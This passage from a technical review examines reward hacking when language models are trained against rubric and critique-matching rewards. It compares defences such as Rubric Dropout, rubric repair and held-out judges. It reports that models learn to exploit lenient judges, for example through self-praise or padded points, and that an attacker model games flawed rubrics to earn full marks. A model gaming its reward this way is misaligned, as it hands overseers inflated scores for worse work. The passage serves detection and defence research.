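| Health questions | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

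The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each task, the model exploited the bonus sooner when the ratio was higher. This is probably because training on the clean score already reinforces features that accompany good work, so the model produces them and receives the bonus more often.

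If the same holds for critiques, the first biases to cause trouble will be those that favour features of good critiques. For example, sound critiques often cite figures, so models would be quick to exploit a matcher that is lenient toward any remark containing a number. Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before training.

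The late onsets also show that short experiments can miss hacking. The rationale-consistency models were trained for only two passes over HelpSteer3, which is roughly 300 steps at the published batch size. Real biases will usually be smaller and less consistent than a planted bonus of 0.5, so they may take even longer to appear.

### Missing and mistaken criteria

A perfect judge can still reward bad work if the criteria are incomplete. After the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the trained and untrained models' answers. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

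Criteria that checked whether an answer included something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. The researchers present this as a correlation, but it is what one would expect from a reward that gives so little weight to mistakes.

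Lists of human critique points have the same bias, since each item is scored on whether the machine critique contains something. Neither F1 nor Keypoint-F1 penalises a false extra point more than a true one.

Criteria can also be wrong, especially if a language model wrote them. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks in which the supplied documents can't support the conclusion the question demands. One asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contain no such figure. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task in which one criterion gave full marks for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer scored 36.

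The benchmark counts a rubric as exploited if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and an attacker, Claude Opus 5, exploited between 8% and 26% of each model's rubrics. On 45 especially difficult tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker exploited none of the 45 rubrics that followed the researchers' notes on what an honest answer could claim.

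These rates may overstate the danger in training, because the attacker could read the rubric, while the rubric affects a model in training only through the reward. But they are relevant to any method whose reference points come from a language model, as in EnGRICH and much of R-Align's data. If the reference contains a mistake, a model can get full reward by repeating it, and neither the matcher nor the formula will detect the mistake.

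### What each defence addresses

| Defence | Error it addresses | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching | Formula: one broad point matches several | Critiques, effect not isolated |
| Limit on the number of points | Formula: padding is free | Critiques, in evaluation only |
| Duplicate check | Matcher: credit for repetition | Critiques, effect not isolated |
| Process reward only for right verdicts | Formula: the verdict doesn't count | Critiques |
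| Updating the learned reward | Learned reward: outdated predictions | Critiques |
| Dropping random criteria | Judge: the same mistake pays at every step | Rubrics |
| Repairing criteria before training | Formula: missing or vague criteria | Rubrics |
| Stronger held-out judge | Detects judge errors | Rubrics; before and after training for critiques |
| Human audit | Detects both kinds of error | Critiques, small samples |

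### Matching rules and limits

One-to-one matching stops a broad remark from matching several human points, and it works well with a limit on the number of points. If all eight critiques in a GRPO group have exactly five points, recall, precision and F1 rank them in the same order, and padding gains nothing. A model could try to evade the limit by packing several criticisms into one item, but one-to-one matching credits that item with only one match.

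Wang and colleagues set no limit in training, where one would remove the incentive to add guesses at the end of the list.

The duplicate check works against exact copies, but it gives a critique that makes three sound points and repeats one of them the same zero as GENERIC. The result also depends on what the matcher counts as repetition. The human critique of the drug study praises A for the correct sample size and blames B for the wrong one, and a strict matcher might treat a machine critique that did both as repetitive. If copies were merged before counting, repetition would neither raise nor lower the score, but the same matcher would still have to recognize reworded copies.

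### Rewarding critiques only when the verdict is right

Withholding the process reward from wrong verdicts helped RM-NLHF only slightly. In a more drastic test, the Qwen-Character team removed the separate outcome reward and relied on MetaRM's prediction alone. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy hardly changed (55.8%, against 55.5% with both rewards). An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average accuracy fell from 63.6% to 61.4%, and its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 52.0% to 35.6%.

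The outcome reward is therefore a useful but limited safeguard. As the calculation for repetition showed, a model can lose some accuracy and still increase its overall reward if its remaining correct verdicts earn enough extra process reward. Giving the process reward a smaller weight weakens this incentive when the two rewards are added, but multiplied rewards have no such weight to reduce.

### Updating the learned reward

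In the Qwen-Character team's comparison, the Qwen model averaged 55.5% accuracy when MetaRM was updated at every step and 54.9% when it was frozen. Llama averaged 63.6% and 62.7%. These gains are small, but frequent updates should matter more in longer runs, because the frozen version's accuracy kept falling. Updating too aggressively, with a higher learning rate and two passes over the data each time, reduced the Qwen model's accuracy to 54.1%.

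Updates keep MetaRM close to the matcher, so they can't correct the matcher's errors. If the matcher starts to accept repeated points, MetaRM will learn to accept them too.

### Dropping random criteria

*Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion is then rewarded only on some steps, while a response that is better in many respects usually still scores well. The method scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them.

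GPT-4o mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided an independent score. With half of the criteria dropped, an 8-billion-parameter model's independent score late in training was about 2 points higher in medicine (30.1 against 28.2 without dropout) and 7 points higher in science (57.4 against 50.4). Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

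Near-duplicate criteria make random removal less effective. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, which improved the independent score further at all three model sizes.

The method would need changes to work on critiques. It always keeps at least three criteria, but the human critique in the drug-study example has only three points, and EnGRICH's lists have at most five. Dropping points also conflicts with F1. If the human's point about length is removed, PARAPHRASE has three points to the human's two and scores 0.8, while a critique that never mentioned the length scores 1. Training would favour the less complete critique on that step. Keypoint-F1 avoids this because it ignores machine points outside the list.

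Dropout also can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote, so it offers no protection for true faults that annotators overlooked.

### Repairing criteria before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for missing criteria before training starts. One language model writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but has a serious defect. If the judge gives it full marks and a separate model confirms the defect, a repair model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad response loses marks and a reviewing model approves the new wording. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

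In one of the paper's examples, the original rubric checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France. A response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the repair adds a criterion for the city's location.

Across nine test sets, the repaired rubrics distinguished good responses from bad ones 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics from a single prompt. When the attacking model wrote ordinary responses instead of deliberately deceptive ones, accuracy was 72.8%, so the search for exploits seems to account for much of the gain. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

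For critiques, an attacker could write a bad critique that matches every human point, such as a version of PADDED with false remarks, and the repair could add a rule against inventing faults. The repair could also add the causal error in NEW POINT to the list. But then the reference would no longer contain only what people wrote, and the score would partly measure a language model's assessment of quality as well as agreement. That may be worthwhile where annotators miss a lot, if someone checks the additions. Qin and colleagues found that asking for faithful use of the evidence wasn't enough to prevent bad criteria, since the attacker still exploited 22% to 49% of the rubrics that three leading models wrote with that instruction for the 45 difficult tasks.

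### Held-out judges and human audits

A stronger judge is usually too expensive to score every output. *Rubric Dropout* ran its independent judge only every 20 steps because it cost 20 times as much per token as the training judge. This was still frequent enough to catch the peak in its scores. For rationale consistency, DeepSeek-R1 rescored the critiques only before and after training, which would miss a rise and partial fall in scores in between.

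The choice of judge can greatly change the result. Qin and colleagues had three models decide whether the same 45 answers were dishonest enough to count as exploits. The exploit rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 75.6% with GPT-5.6-sol and 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The trend is therefore more informative to a developer than the level. A judge that is always too strict lowers the whole curve, but its strictness alone can't make the curve fall while the training reward rises.

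Signals that take less compute than the stronger judge can show when to use it. Critique length, the number of repeated points and a widening gap between process and outcome reward would all have exposed the Qwen-Character team's failure. Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking without seeing the clean score. It found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps and a maximum of 82. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three.

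Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in the prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses dropped when the rubric was removed. The drop shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. The signal had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. A version for critiques could put the human points in the prompt, though it would not detect faults that those points leave out.

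Human audits can detect errors that all the language models share. The audits of critique matchers used fixed sets of 49 and 53 critiques. To detect hacking, people should instead examine high-scoring critiques from several stages of training, checking whether the credited matches are real and whether the unmatched points are true.

The sample needn't be large if the problem is serious. If the share of false matches rose from 39% to 65%, as it did with the weak medical judge, checking 100 matches from each of two stages would almost certainly reveal it. A rise from 15% to 21% would be too small to distinguish from chance at that sample size.
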